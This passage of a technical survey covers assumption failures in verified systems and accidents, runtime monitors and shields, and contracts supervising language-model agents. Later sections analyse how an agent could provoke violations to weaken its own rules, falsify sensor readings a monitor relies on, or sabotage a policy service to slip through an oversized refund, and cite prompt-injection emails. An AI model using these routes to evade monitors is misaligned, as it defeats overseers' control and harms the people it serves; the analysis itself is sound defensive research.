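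Another team assumed that a fault in their robot's engine would disappear when the robot reached its starting square. The environment moves first in each round, so it would have to repair the engine before the robot's next move was known. If the engine was still faulty when the robot arrived, the assumption was already false. The team found this by rereading the program that simulated the environment. They changed the assumption so that the repair comes one step after the robot's arrival, and the controller then worked as they expected.

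Every participant also found bugs in specifications that were realizable and well-separated. One team had written assumptions where it needed guarantees, so the controller could assume something it should have enforced, and both checks still passed. Some faults appeared only once in many runs, so one team built on work that it later found to be wrong.

The checks became harder to use as the specifications grew. One explanation of how a controller could break its assumptions had more than 150 states, and the team gave up trying to follow it. Another team waited at least half an hour for each check.

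The study covers one university and one tool, and it had no comparison group writing the same controllers as ordinary programs, which would also have had bugs. The record does show clearly that students learned about impossible specifications first, from the tool, and about bad assumptions later, mostly from watching a simulated robot misbehave.

Automatically generated specifications can have the same problem. In *Realizability Is Not Enough*, Conner, Luzier and colleagues (2026) present software that turns a description of a robot's abilities into a specification and then into a working controller. They used it to fly a small quadcopter. An action such as planning a route may fail and need another try, so the specification has to cover repeated attempts. They compared several ways of writing this, and with one of them the synthesis tool could report success but return a controller that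 entered a cycle from which the robot could never reach its goal.

Their software therefore tests the specification for well-separation before synthesis and treats a failure as a warning. After synthesis, it checks the controller for dead ends and for cycles that cut off the goal, and does not install a controller that has either. This second check applies only to the controller that was produced, so a specification can fail the well-separation test and still produce a controller that passes.

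### Bugs at the edges of verified programs

For *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems with machine-checked proofs. Each system keeps copies of data on several servers and follows a protocol meant to keep the copies consistent. Such protocols are notoriously hard to implement.

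The researchers found 16 bugs, and none of them was in a protocol:

- Eleven were in or around the "shim layer", the unverified code that connects the verified program to the network, the disk and the operating system. Five concerned communication, three concerned the disk and three concerned limits on resources such as memory.
- Two were in specifications.
- Three were in the tools that check the proofs.

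Chapar guarantees that nobody sees an effect without its cause. Suppose Ann posts "no question yet" and then replaces it with a question. Ben reads the question and posts an answer. If the network then delivers a second copy of Ann's first message, the server applies it again, and Carol sees Ben's answer beside "no question yet". Chapar reused a published algorithm without carrying over its assumption that the network is reliable. The servers exchanged their updates over UDP, a protocol that can lose or duplicate messages. Chapar's developers replied that the guarantee holds whenever the communication properties in their formal model hold, which is true, but UDP does not ensure those properties.

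Verdi's shim layer assumed that a single network read returns a complete request, although the operating system may deliver it in pieces. It also assumed that a crash never leaves a disk write half finished. Every 1,000 events, it erased its old saved state before the new state was safely on disk, so a crash at that moment lost data. And it assumed that a client's request contains no stray line breaks. A client that put one in the right place could make the server run a second command. This rarely happens by accident, but an attacker would try it early on.

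One of Verdi's bugs was in the verified code itself. When a server has been offline, the leading server lists the entries it missed, using a function that calls itself once for each entry. If there are more than about 500,000 entries, these calls exhaust the memory reserved for them and the leader crashes. Another server then takes over and may crash for the same reason, until none is left. The proof did not cover memory use. This bug belongs with the assumptions that a system itself falsifies, because the program used up memory that its correctness depended on.

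IronFleet's developers had proved that their messages always fit in a network packet, whereas oversized packets caused crashes in Verdi. Fonseca and colleagues found no shim-layer bugs in IronFleet, which also had the fewest unverified parts.

IronFleet's faults were in its specification and tools. The researchers changed seven lines to disable the code that discards repeated requests, and the altered program still passed verification because the specification did not require each request to take effect only once. The developers answered that their definition of correctness didn't include this requirement. A programmer who builds a banking system on such a server may well assume that it does, and the system could pay a bill twice.

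The bug in IronFleet's tools was more alarming. If the program that searches for proofs crashed, another program read only the first part of the output and reported success, so it would have approved any program, even one that asserted "false". The crash was easy to trigger because IronFleet's distribution included incompatible libraries.

Fonseca and colleagues attribute all 16 bugs to incorrect assumptions, which is a loose use of the term. In one of the two specification bugs, a test checked the wrong variable. That could be described as assuming the test was right, but any mistake could be described in a similar way. The term fits the 11 shim-layer bugs much better, because in each case the verified program expected something that the surrounding code or system did not provide.

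The researchers also looked at about 550 bug reports from four unverified systems over one year. Twelve concerned protocols, and each system had at least one of these. The researchers warn against comparing totals, since the unverified systems are large products with many users and the verified ones are research prototypes. Still, the proofs seem to have worked where they applied. The remaining faults were concentrated in a few hundred lines of code just outside the proofs, which is useful for a tester to know. The team's testing tools detect 13 of the 16 bugs, but the team built them after finding the bugs, so we can't infer from this figure how many new bugs the tools would find.

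### Ariane 5

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its flight. An inquiry board under the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions traced the loss to software that had flown without trouble on Ariane 4:

1. A program in the navigation unit converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed into a 16-bit integer, which can be no larger than 32,767.
2. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed about five times as fast as Ariane 4, and the number was too large.
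3. The conversion failed and the unit shut down, as its specification required. The backup unit ran the same program and had shut down a fraction of a second earlier.
4. The main computer interpreted an error report from the unit as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go. The rocket turned sharply into the airstream and broke apart.

The original engineers identified seven conversions that could overflow. They protected four and left three unprotected to save computing time, because those values were physically limited or had a large margin. This reasoning was correct for Ariane 4's trajectory. The specification for Ariane 5's unit did not include the new trajectory, and the reason for leaving the three conversions unprotected was not recorded in the program. The program served no purpose after lift-off on Ariane 5. It kept running because on Ariane 4 that had allowed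 a quick restart after a late hold in the countdown.

A second assumption also failed. The designers had planned for random hardware faults, against which an identical spare is good protection, but identical software fails in both units at once. The aircraft power system had the same weakness, since its calculated safety depended on rectifiers failing independently.

In 1997 Jean-Marc Jézéquel and Bertrand Meyer, the originator of design by contract, argued that a precondition on the conversion would have prevented the loss, because anyone who reused the program would have found the limit stated in it. But someone would still have had to compare the limit with Ariane 5's trajectory, which the unit's specification did not include. After the accident, engineers combined the two by running the software with the real flight data, and easily reproduced the failure.

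### Recalled medical devices

In *Modeling and Integrating Physical Environment Assumptions in Medical Cyber-Physical System Design*, Fu, Guo and colleagues attribute several US Food and Drug Administration recalls to designers' implicit assumptions about the physical environment. For example, a designer might assume that a ventilator will operate at room temperature and not consider its use in an ambulance in winter.

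One paper proposes a mathematical form for environment assumptions, with rules for combining them, and applies it to a recalled ventilator. Verification tools can then use the assumptions, and medical staff can review them. Staff review may matter more for finding unstated conditions, because a nurse knows where the ventilator will actually stand. But the case study started from a known recall, so the missing condition was already known, as it had not been to the designers.

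### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. Both aircraft had a new flight-control function called MCAS, which tilted the horizontal tail to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. Each aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. On both flights that sensor gave a false reading, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down.

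Boeing's safety assessment assumed that pilots would recognise the unwanted movement caused by such a fault, counteract it with the normal controls and, if necessary, switch off the motor that moves the tail. According to a 2020 report by the US House transportation committee, federal guidance allowed designers to assume that pilots would respond within four seconds. The committee also found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012, and had judged the result catastrophic.

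MCAS could move the tail by 0.27 degrees a second, up to 2.5 degrees each time. A pilot who reacted after four seconds had about 1.1 degrees to correct, and one who reacted after ten had the full 2.5. If the pilot corrected the movement and the sensor still gave a high reading, MCAS started again five seconds later. The Lion Air captain countered it more than 20 times.

The assumption about pilots was in writing, but it was false, at least for these crews. The US National Transportation Safety Board gave part of the reason in 2019. When Boeing tested pilots' reactions in a simulator, it reproduced the tail's movement but not the faulty sensor that could cause it. In the real aircraft, the same sensor also made the control column shake violently and triggered warnings about speed and altitude. The crews had to make sense of this while the nose kept dropping, and Boeing had left MCAS out of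 their manuals.

In this case, therefore, the system was partly responsible for making its own assumption false. The aircraft relied on its pilots to respond quickly and calmly, but presented them with several other emergencies at the same moment. The flight stabiliser that Bloem, Ehlers and Könighofer describe raises the same problem.

### What a contract would have exposed

| Case | How the assumption failed | Would a contract have exposed it? |
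|---|---|---|
| Forklift breaks its fork | Unstated | Only if someone had thought of the fork's limit |
| Forklift stops between stations | Falsified by the system | Yes, with a well-separation check |
| Engine repaired as the robot arrives | Falsified by the system | Yes, with the same check |
| Chapar applies a message twice | Lost in reuse | Yes, if the network had a contract too |
| Verdi expects whole requests and complete disk writes | Unstated | Yes, if the operating system had a contract too |
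| Verdi's leader runs out of memory | Falsified by the system | Only if the contract covered memory |
| Ariane 5 | Lost in reuse | Yes, if the trajectory was in a contract too |
| Recalled medical devices | Unstated | Only if someone had thought of the condition |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Stated but false, and partly falsified by the system | No, though it would have shown what depended on the pilots |

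Contracts help most when two written descriptions exist and nobody has compared them. UDP's documentation does not guarantee that packets arrive without duplicates, so a designer who tried to prove Chapar's no-duplicates assumption from it would have failed and would have known where the problem was. The clearest case is an assumption lost in reuse, because someone once knew the limit and only had to pass it on.

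If Ariane 5's navigation unit had come with a contract but its trajectory had not, the unit's assumption could not have been checked against the trajectory and would have stayed on the list of undischarged assumptions. An open item is less helpful than a warning that the number is too large, but it gives a reviewer something to ask about.

How easily unstated assumptions can be found depends largely on what the component is connected to. Writing a contract for Verdi's disk operations would have meant reading the operating system's manual, but no manual covers everything that might be unusual about the places where people use ventilators.

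Boeing wrote down its assumptions about the 737 MAX, but only more realistic tests could have shown that the pilots would respond too slowly. A contract might have helped earlier, during development, when Boeing raised the limit on how far MCAS could move the tail at one time from 0.6 degrees to 2.5. Because the new version could push the nose down further, it probably needed quicker or more skilful pilots, a stronger assumption that would have kept it from refining the old version's contract. A formal comparison would have required someone to approve the stronger assumption explicitly.

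### The failures that left no record

We cannot estimate how often assumptions fail from these accidents, because investigators study systems that have already failed. A false assumption leads to no accident report if the conditions that would make it cause a failure never occur, or if an engineer corrects it after reading a contract. Accident records therefore omit the cases where contracts worked. Even if half of all investigated accidents involved an unstated assumption, we could not conclude that half of all unstated assumptions cause accidents, or that writing them down would prevent half of the accidents.

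Hindsight also distorts the sorting of cases into unstated assumptions and stated but false ones. After a rocket breaks up, anyone can name a condition that would have saved it and call it an unstated assumption, but the designers faced a long list of possible conditions, most of which would never matter. Cases in which the assumption was stated but false are easier to establish because investigators can find the document that states it, so these cases may look more common than they are.

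The day before the Lion Air crash, the same aircraft flew from Bali to Jakarta with the same faulty sensor, and MCAS pushed the nose down on that flight too. The crew, who had a third pilot with them in the cockpit, switched off the motor that moves the tail and landed safely. Boeing's assumption about pilots would have looked sound if judged by that flight alone.

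## Experiments with checking assumptions while a system runs

A monitor is a program that compares sensor readings with a written assumption while the system runs, and raises an alarm when they disagree. This can sometimes reveal a false assumption before it causes an accident.

### From a written assumption to an alarm

A monitor adds a second guarantee to a contract, that an alarm goes off if the assumption fails. *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (Sokolsky, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) builds such monitors from the component's source code. Its example is a program that calculates the distance travelled from a list of GPS points. The program assumes that each line holds a timestamp, a latitude and a longitude, that latitudes lie between −90 and 90 and longitudes between −180 and 180, and that timestamps never decrease.

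To build the monitor, a tool first lists the values the program reads, in order. A person then adds the conditions on those values, such as the range of latitudes. A final check confirms that inputs meeting the contract's assumption cannot set off the alarm.

This check rules out false alarms but not missed ones. Sokolsky and colleagues compare two versions of the program, one that reads a number at a time and one that reads a line at a time. If a new sensor adds an altitude to each point, the first version reads the altitude as the next timestamp, the values soon go out of range, and the monitor raises repeated alarms. The second version skips the altitude and still gives the right answer. If the line breaks disappear instead, the first version works as before, but the second reads only the first point and reports a wrong distance. The monitor raises no alarm because it receives only what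 the program's input routine passes on, and that one point is normal. If the data ended with a count of the points, the monitor could detect the loss.

### How much warning a monitor gives

A monitor can detect a broken safety assumption at the first violation if a sensor measures the right quantity. It can never establish that a liveness assumption has failed, because the expected event may still happen. A designer can replace "eventually" with a deadline, but the deadline is a stronger assumption and may fail when the original would have held. Without a deadline, the monitor has to leave the verdict open, as the monitors for language-model agents in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) do while a response is still due.

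Even instant detection may come too late. Suppose the tank has a flow meter that reports continuously, and the inflow jumps from 5 litres a minute to 7. The drain removes only 6, so the level keeps rising even after the drain opens. The time left depends on the level at the moment of the jump:

| Tank when the inflow jumps | Time until 100 litres | The same, if the alarm also signals the drain at once |
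|---|---|---|
| 50 litres, just read | 8 minutes | 44 minutes |
| 89.9 litres, just read | 87 seconds | about 4 minutes |
| 99.9 litres, drain just opening | 6 seconds | 6 seconds |

If the meter reported only once a minute, up to 60 of the 87 seconds could pass before the alarm. That could leave only 27 seconds, and the drain takes a minute to open.

Opening the drain early only postpones the overflow, so something has to cut off the inflow. Suppose the alarm closes a shut-off valve within 30 seconds. The extra 2 litres a minute then add at most one litre before the valve closes, and the designer can make room for it by lowering the drain's threshold from 90 litres to 89. The level stays below 100 litres even when the original assumption fails, but the new proof still depends on the inflow never exceeding 7 litres a minute and the valve closing in time.

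### Monitors derived from a proof

Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, derive monitors automatically from a model that someone has already proved safe. Their running example is also a water tank. The controller chooses a net flow f, which is negative when the tank is draining, and it runs at least once every ε seconds. If x is the current level and m the maximum, the model allows only flows that satisfy

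−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x) / ε

so that even ε seconds at the chosen flow cannot take the level past m.

The simplest monitor would check whether the level is still at most m, but by the time it raised an alarm, the tank would already have overflowed. ModelPlex instead checks whether the proved model could have produced the latest measurements from the previous ones. A theorem prover reduces this question to arithmetic beforehand, so the running system only has to insert numbers. For the tank, with x⁺ and f⁺ as the new level and flow and t⁺ as the time since the controller last ran, the main conditions are:

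- −1 ≤ f⁺ ≤ (m − x) / ε, so the controller chose a permitted flow;
- x⁺ = x + f⁺t⁺, so the flow explains the change in level;
- 0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ ε, so the controller ran on time.

Mitsch and Platzer prove that if the system starts in a permitted state and every pair of successive measurements passes the monitor, the system is safe at the latest measurement. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a study of the RSS rules for automated cars, explains that the safety proof also covers the newly measured state because the model connects it to the previous one. This partly answers Smith's complaint that a correctness proof only compares two descriptions. The monitor compares the model with the world, though only for the variables in the model and only at the moments of measurement.

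A system that is safe now may not be safe a second later, so ModelPlex has three kinds of monitor. A controller monitor checks each command before it reaches the equipment. A model monitor checks afterwards whether the physical system behaved as the model allows. A prediction monitor checks whether a command would keep the system safe until the next check, even if the physical behaviour deviated from the model within a stated bound. Lowering the tank's threshold to 89 litres relies on the same kind of bound. Mitsch and Platzer point out that no monitor can guarantee safety between measurements if the physical system may deviate from the model without limit.

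After an alarm, another controller has to take over. ModelPlex borrows the Simplex arrangement, in which an experimental controller normally runs the system and a trusted controller takes over when the experimental one misbehaves. According to *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), ModelPlex's monitors, unlike those in Simplex, are proved correct and check the whole model, including the physics. The trusted controller also has to act early enough. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) shows that its monitors detect a physical deviation at the earliest possible point, but its argument for recovery assumes that the trusted controller takes over when the deviation begins.

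Mitsch and Platzer tested the monitors in a simulation of the tank, with a controller that ran every two seconds and sometimes chose unsafe flows. At 4 seconds, the controller monitor rejected an unsafe command and the fallback drained the tank. At 12 seconds, an unexpected extra inflow began. The model monitor detected it at 14 seconds, and the fallback again kept the tank safe. By then the extra inflow had added a tenth of the tank's maximum level. A check on the controller alone would have missed this inflow. This was a single run with a small disturbance, so it illustrates the method but doesn't show how often the fallback would act in time.

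The controller monitors derived for cruise control, a speed-limit system and a ground robot are formulas with 78 to 163 operations, which a computer can evaluate very quickly. Monitors for the complete model can be much larger. An older version of the software produced one with 19,850 operations for the speed-limit system.

Real measurements never match an exact equation, so a monitor without tolerance would keep calling the fallback. Mitsch and Platzer therefore extend the model with limits on sensor error, clock drift and disturbance. The controller must then allow for the worst error within those limits, so it fills the tank more slowly.

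### What to deliver after a violation

Draining the tank is safe, but the owner may want to keep some water. Bloem and colleagues set four goals for controllers. One is to avoid being lazy when an assumption fails, and their survey describes several ways to achieve this.

A k-resilient controller delivers its full guarantee as long as at most k violations of the safety assumptions occur between quiet periods long enough for it to recover. Suppose each violation of the tank's assumption is a minute in which 7 litres flow in instead of 5, which adds at most 2 litres. A threshold of 88 litres allows for one such minute, and a threshold of 86 allows for two. Recovery takes about 12 minutes, the time the level needs to fall from just under 100 litres to 88 with 5 litres a minute coming in and 6 going out. Ehlers and Topcu have a method for synthesizing k-resilient controllers that also shows the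 designer which assumptions can be violated without losing the guarantee. If tolerating violations of one assumption means not tolerating those of another, the method lists the best available choices.

Robust synthesis allows some guarantee failures when an assumption is violated, but keeps them in proportion to the violation. In one of the survey's examples, a controller must grant every request from two clients but never grant both at once, under the assumption that the clients never make requests at the same time. If they do so once, the plain implication lets the controller ignore every later request. A robust controller refuses one of the two simultaneous requests and then resumes normal operation. A synthesis tool can count the steps at which the assumption fails and the steps at which the guarantee fails, and look for a controller with the lowest worst-case ratio of guarantee failures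 to assumption failures.

Suppose the tank is already full and the inflow stays at 7 litres a minute. With the drain open, 60 litres an hour spill onto the floor. If the controller closed the drain, 420 litres an hour would spill, and the original contract would permit that too.

Counting steps works only for safety properties. Some robust methods also handle specifications with liveness assumptions, but they assume that these always hold. Bloem and colleagues add that existing methods optimise only for the worst case, so the resulting controllers may still be lazy when the environment is more helpful.

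### Weaker guarantees under weaker assumptions

D’Ippolito, Braberman and colleagues, in *Robust Degradation and Enhancement of Robot Mission Behaviour in Unpredictable Environments*, let the designer decide in advance what the system should deliver as its assumptions fail. Their robot visits five regions, where it may find rewards or suffer damage, and it mainly wants the reward in region 1. The designer writes a stack of models, from the most idealised to the most realistic:

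| Tier | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Each region reliably gives its own reward | Keep collecting the main reward and at least one other |
| 3 | The main reward appears within five attempts | Collect the main reward within seven actions |
| 2 | The robot always arrives where it was sent | Keep collecting the main reward and returning to base |
| 1 | The robot may arrive in a neighbouring region | Avoid serious damage |

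The robot starts in the highest tier for which a controller exists. If something happens that a tier's model rules out, the software disables that tier and any above it, and the robot continues with the guarantees of the lower tiers. To make this possible, no tier's controller may do anything that the controllers below it would not do. For instance, the robot never heads for region 3, because it might slip into region 4 and be damaged. This holds even in the higher tiers, which assume that the robot never slips.

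Tier 2 also assumes that the main reward will eventually appear if the robot keeps visiting region 1, which is a liveness assumption. Tier 3 instead assumes a limit on the number of attempts, which a monitor can check. If the limit proves too strict, the robot still has tier 2's guarantee. An unlucky run of attempts that exceeds the limit is improbable for any one reward, but it will almost certainly happen if the robot repeats its mission for long enough. The software can later restore a tier if it can construct a new controller for that tier from the robot's current state.

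Synthesis took about three seconds and produced a combined controller with 2,427 states. D'Ippolito and colleagues demonstrated a similar stack on a small humanoid robot, with coloured balls as rewards. When they broke an assumption, the robot dropped to a lower tier and carried on. They did not measure it against a robot with only one model.

### Runtime shields for learning agents

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives rewards and gradually comes to favour the actions that earn more. Some of the actions it tries may be dangerous. A runtime shield is a program that blocks dangerous actions, both during and after training.

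In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) compute shields from a model of the environment. For each state and action, their tool calculates the probability of reaching an unsafe state if every later choice is as safe as possible. The designer sets a limit on this probability, for example 5% within 15 steps. A pre-shield offers the agent only the actions within the limit, while a post-shield lets the agent choose and replaces any choice that exceeds it. If every available action exceeds the limit, the pre-shield allows the least risky ones.

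The designer usually has to write the model by hand, and it plays the same role as the assumption in a contract. If the model is wrong, the shield may block harmless actions and permit dangerous ones.

### Rewriting the specification during a run

Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, built a shield that changes when its assumptions fail. It works from a GR(1) specification, the restricted kind that tools can turn into controllers efficiently. When a monitor finds a violation, the software:

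1. weakens the assumptions until they allow what has just happened;
2. checks whether a controller can still deliver all the guarantees;
3. if not, weakens the guarantees until a controller exists;
4. constructs a new shield.

One of the two test environments is a simulated mine with a pump. The pump must run after the water gets high and must stay off after a methane reading, because running it then could cause an explosion. The specification assumes that high water and methane never occur together. The agents trained for 200,000 steps in a mine where this assumption held, and the researchers then tested them in a mine where it did not. No controller can follow both rules in the second mine, so the repair changes the first rule to require pumping only when the water is high and there is no methane.

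The following table gives averages over ten training runs for the learning agents. Rewards are negative because they consist of pumping costs and penalties, so numbers closer to zero are better.

| Controller | Success in training | Success after the change | Reward after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed controller, original specification | 100% | 0% | −821 |
| Fixed controller, repaired specification | 100% | 100% | −1,018 |
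| Learning agent, no shield | 0% | 0% | −672 |
| Learning agent, fixed shield with both rules | 100% | 0% | −747 |
| Learning agent, adaptive shield | 100% | 100% | −765 |
| CPO | 100% | 1% | −780 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 100% | 1% | −691 |

CPO and PPO-Lagrangian are learning methods that train an agent to stay within safety limits but do not block its actions. The fixed shield allowed whatever action the agent chose whenever the two rules conflicted, and the agent then ran the pump in methane. The adaptive shield prevented this with almost no loss of reward. A controller succeeds here if it follows the repaired rules, so high water during methane doesn't count as a failure for any of the controllers.

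The other environment is the Atari game Seaquest, in which a submarine rescues divers and must surface before its oxygen runs out. The specification assumes that the submarine uses one unit of oxygen per step. In the test, consumption doubled once the supply fell to 48 units. The repair dropped the requirement to rescue divers at the two deepest levels and kept the rule about oxygen. Agents with the original fixed shield almost always ran out of oxygen, and agents with the adaptive shield never did. The adaptive agents scored 59 points on average, compared with 76 for agents that had the repaired shield from the start and about 20 for CPO and PPO-Lagrangian. With five training runs each, the gap between 59 and 76 could be due to chance.

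The perfect safety record depends partly on when consumption doubled. The submarine had 48 units left at that point, and surfacing from the deepest level takes 23 moves, or 46 units at the doubled rate. If consumption had doubled at 40 units, the original shield might already have let the submarine reach the bottom, because surfacing from there used to take only 23 units. The submarine would then have had too few units to surface, and no repair could have changed that.

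### Whether an agent could loosen its own constraints

A learning agent might learn to violate assumptions if doing so leads to weaker rules. This can happen when no controller can meet the old guarantee under a weakened assumption, because the procedure then weakens the guarantee too. Weakening the assumption alone does not loosen the rules, since the same guarantee must then hold in more environments.

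Suppose an agent controls the tank's supply valve, but the specification treats the inflow as part of the environment. The agent opens the valve fully, the inflow reaches 8 litres a minute, and the monitor reports that the assumption of at most 5 has failed. The repair allows for an inflow of 8, but the drain can't keep up with that, so the repaired specification might require the level to stay below 100 only while the inflow is at most 5. The agent can then flood the room without violating the specification. If the specification had listed the valve as something the agent controls, the synthesis tool would have found that the agent could keep the inflow at 5, and the guarantee would not have needed weakening.

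Georgescu and colleagues' procedure offers some protection against this. It weakens guarantees only when it has to, looks for the smallest change that works, and keeps a readable record of what it changed and why. But the smallest logical change may not be the least harmful one. In the mine, the procedure could have relaxed either rule, and the researchers chose to relax the pumping rule because running the pump in methane is so dangerous. Their theorem ensures that the repaired specification is achievable, but it doesn't protect any particular guarantee. A designer could add that protection by listing the rules that no repair may change without a person's approval.

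The experiments don't test the objection, because the agents trained only in environments where the assumptions held. They never had a chance to learn that a violation could relax the rules. In Seaquest, an agent can cause the violation by staying underwater until its oxygen falls to 48 units. A direct test would let repairs happen during training and measure whether agents learn to provoke them. Georgescu and colleagues leave adversarial settings to future work.

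D'Ippolito and colleagues' stack is less vulnerable to this problem because the designer chooses every weaker guarantee beforehand. An agent might still gain by disabling a tier, but it could get a rule that nobody had approved only by also breaking the lowest tier's assumptions.

### Who controls the sensors

All these methods rely on sensor readings. ModelPlex can allow for sensor errors up to a stated size, but its theorem does not cover larger ones. On the 737 MAX, a monitor that used the same faulty sensor as MCAS would have accepted the false reading. Comparing the aircraft's two sensors would have shown that they disagreed.

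A monitor can also check different kinds of sensor against each other. Suppose the tank's flow meter sticks at 5 litres a minute while the true inflow is 7. With the drain closed, the level rises by 7 litres in the next minute, but ModelPlex's equation predicts a rise of 5. The monitor can raise an alarm about the mismatch, though it can't identify which instrument is wrong.

An agent that can alter the readings is a harder problem than a broken instrument. The agents in the mine could only switch the pump on or off, so they could not interfere with the methane detector. Sokolsky and colleagues' monitor receives its data through the code of the program it checks, so an agent that could rewrite that code could also change what the monitor receives. They mention placing the monitor in the input library instead, where it would have more direct access to the data. The library would also have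 to be isolated so that an agent could not modify it. If the tank's controller can write to both the flow meter and the level sensor, it can report an inflow of 5 and a matching level, and the monitor will raise no alarm while the tank overflows.

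## Contracts placed on AI agents

A language-model agent usually has many more ways to affect its surroundings than a tank controller. The agent acts by calling tools, which are programs that send emails, make payments, edit files or start other software. Every call and result passes through an interface, so a monitor can record them as a trace, compare the trace with a contract and stop a call that would violate it before the call runs.

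People in this field also use the word "contract" for simpler arrangements. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) uses it for a budget that limits an agent's computation, tool calls and running time. The paper cites a case in which two agents kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days and ran up a $47,000 bill. A budget could have stopped them, but this kind of contract contains no assumption about how the environment behaves.

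### Temporal contracts over tool calls

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, by Yifeng Xiao, Johnna Liu and Pierluigi Nuzzo, describes ContrAgent, a system that uses assume-guarantee contracts. Each contract is a pair of temporal-logic formulas built from simple tests, such as whether the agent called a certain tool, whether a result matches a pattern, or how many calls the agent has made. ContrAgent turns each formula into a finite automaton that reads the agent's trace one action at a time. The checking uses no language model, so the same trace always gets the same verdict.

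In one ContrAgent example, a customer-service agent must get approval before issuing a refund and may refund at most $42. If the agent has approval but proposes a $50 refund, ContrAgent blocks the call and sends back a short explanation so the agent can try something else.

Liveness properties are easier to handle for agents because an agent's session ends. At the end of the session, ContrAgent reminds the agent of any outstanding requirement, such as sending a confirmation message after a refund, and counts whatever is still missing as a failure.

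At any moment, a contract has one of three values:

- **Active:** neither the assumption nor the guarantee has failed for good.
- **Fail:** the guarantee has failed for good, and the assumption has not.
- **Idle:** the assumption has failed for good, whatever has happened to the guarantee.

ContrAgent computes one verdict from these values on whether the environment has broken any contract's assumption, and another on whether the agent has broken any guarantee it still had to meet. Separating the verdicts at least makes vacuous satisfaction visible.

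### Results on four benchmarks

The researchers tested ContrAgent on four existing benchmarks, with models released in 2025 or earlier.

| Benchmark and task | With ContrAgent | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| SOPBench: follow written procedures in seven customer-service domains | Agent completes 90% of permitted tasks; 98% of forbidden ones are stopped | No safeguard: 91% and 32%. Rules in the prompt: 64% and 94%. A second language model as judge: 24% and 98% |
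| AgentDojo: resist instructions hidden in tool results | 5.3% of attacks succeed | 18.0% without ContrAgent |
| R-Judge: find unsafe behaviour in 571 records | F1 score of 91.8% | GPT-4o: 74.4%. People: about 89% |
| τ²-bench: complete a task four times out of four without breaking a rule | Claude 3.7: 0% of tasks | 25% to 60%, depending on the domain, if only the outcome counts |

SOPBench provides the strongest evidence, because ContrAgent intervened while the agents were working. Switching to a weaker model lowered the prompted agent's safety score from 94% to 45%, while ContrAgent's stayed at 98%. But the same contracts caught only about three quarters of 5,435 recorded unsafe runs by many models. Reading the traces more accurately would have made almost no difference, because the contracts did not cover the remaining cases.

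The AgentDojo figures come from replaying recorded runs up to the first blocked call, so they do not show what the agents would have done next. Of the attacks that ContrAgent missed, 82% involved no malicious tool call. Some of these only changed what the agent wrote in its reply.

The F1 score for R-Judge combines the share of alarms that were correct (97%) with the share of unsafe records that ContrAgent found (87%). On τ²-bench, Claude 3.7 scores zero largely because one rule forbids writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. Without that rule, its scores in the three domains are 59%, 26% and 19%.

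### When the agent breaks the assumption

None of these benchmarks measures what happens when an agent causes an assumption to fail, but we can work it out from ContrAgent's definitions. An assumption can mention only things the environment decides, such as tool results, user messages and permissions, so the agent can't break one just by making a call. But a call may still change what a tool returns later.

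Take a contract that assumes a policy service always returns valid authorisation data, and guarantees that every refund stays within the authorised limit. Suppose the agent also has a tool that changes the service's settings:

1. The agent looks up the limit, which is $42.
2. It changes the settings, and the service stops working properly.
3. Its next lookup returns an invalid record.
4. It issues a refund of $500.

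If ContrAgent is supervising the agent live, it lets the change of settings through unless some guarantee forbids it. The invalid record then permanently breaks the assumption. ContrAgent can withhold this record from the agent, but that doesn't repair the service. Whether the $500 refund violates the guarantee depends on whether the withheld record stays in the monitored trace. If the monitor drops the record, the contract remains active and the refund exceeds the limit. If the monitor keeps it, the contract is idle and the refund is not a violation. The definition of blocking covers the trace only up to the first violation, so it does not settle which case applies.

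When ContrAgent scores a recorded session, nothing can be withheld anymore. The contract ends as idle because the assumption failed. ContrAgent therefore doesn't count the $500 refund as a failure by the agent under this contract, and attributes the fault to the environment.

The order of events doesn't affect this score. If the agent had issued the $500 refund before touching the settings, the refund would still not count as a violation, because the assumption failed later. For the same reason, Friday's surge meant that Monday's overflow at the tank didn't count as a violation. A live monitor, however, would have blocked the early refund. The researchers prove that live and recorded verdicts agree for safety guarantees, but only on traces where the assumption holds.

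A designer can close this gap as in the first repair to the tank, by adding a second contract whose assumption is always true and which forbids the agent to change the service's settings. An agent that changed them would then fail this contract, whatever happened to the other one. ContrAgent checks contracts for contradictions and conflicts but not for assumptions that the agent could falsify, so it does not suggest such repairs. A person who reads the trace could still notice the change of settings.

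### A proof for every call

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) requires the agent to supply a formal proof, before each tool call, that the call will satisfy the contract. A program called the Airlock checks the proof and runs the call only if the proof is correct. The guarantee is meant to hold even if the agent is careless, hijacked by a malicious email or working for somebody else.

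In the main example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to book three nights in hotels and obtain a visa. The agent may commit at most 2,000 euros, may send the family's passport only to the consulate, and may book only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10. The agency receives 300 euros when the agent proves that the work is done. If the agent does not prove this within 30 days, the family gets the money back.

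The agent in the example tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission, but the hotel has no qualifying rating, so no proof exists and the call does not run. The agent then receives an email with instructions to send the passport to another address and tries to follow them, but that call also fails for lack of a proof. The Airlock doesn't need to recognise the commission as a conflict of interest or the email as an attack.

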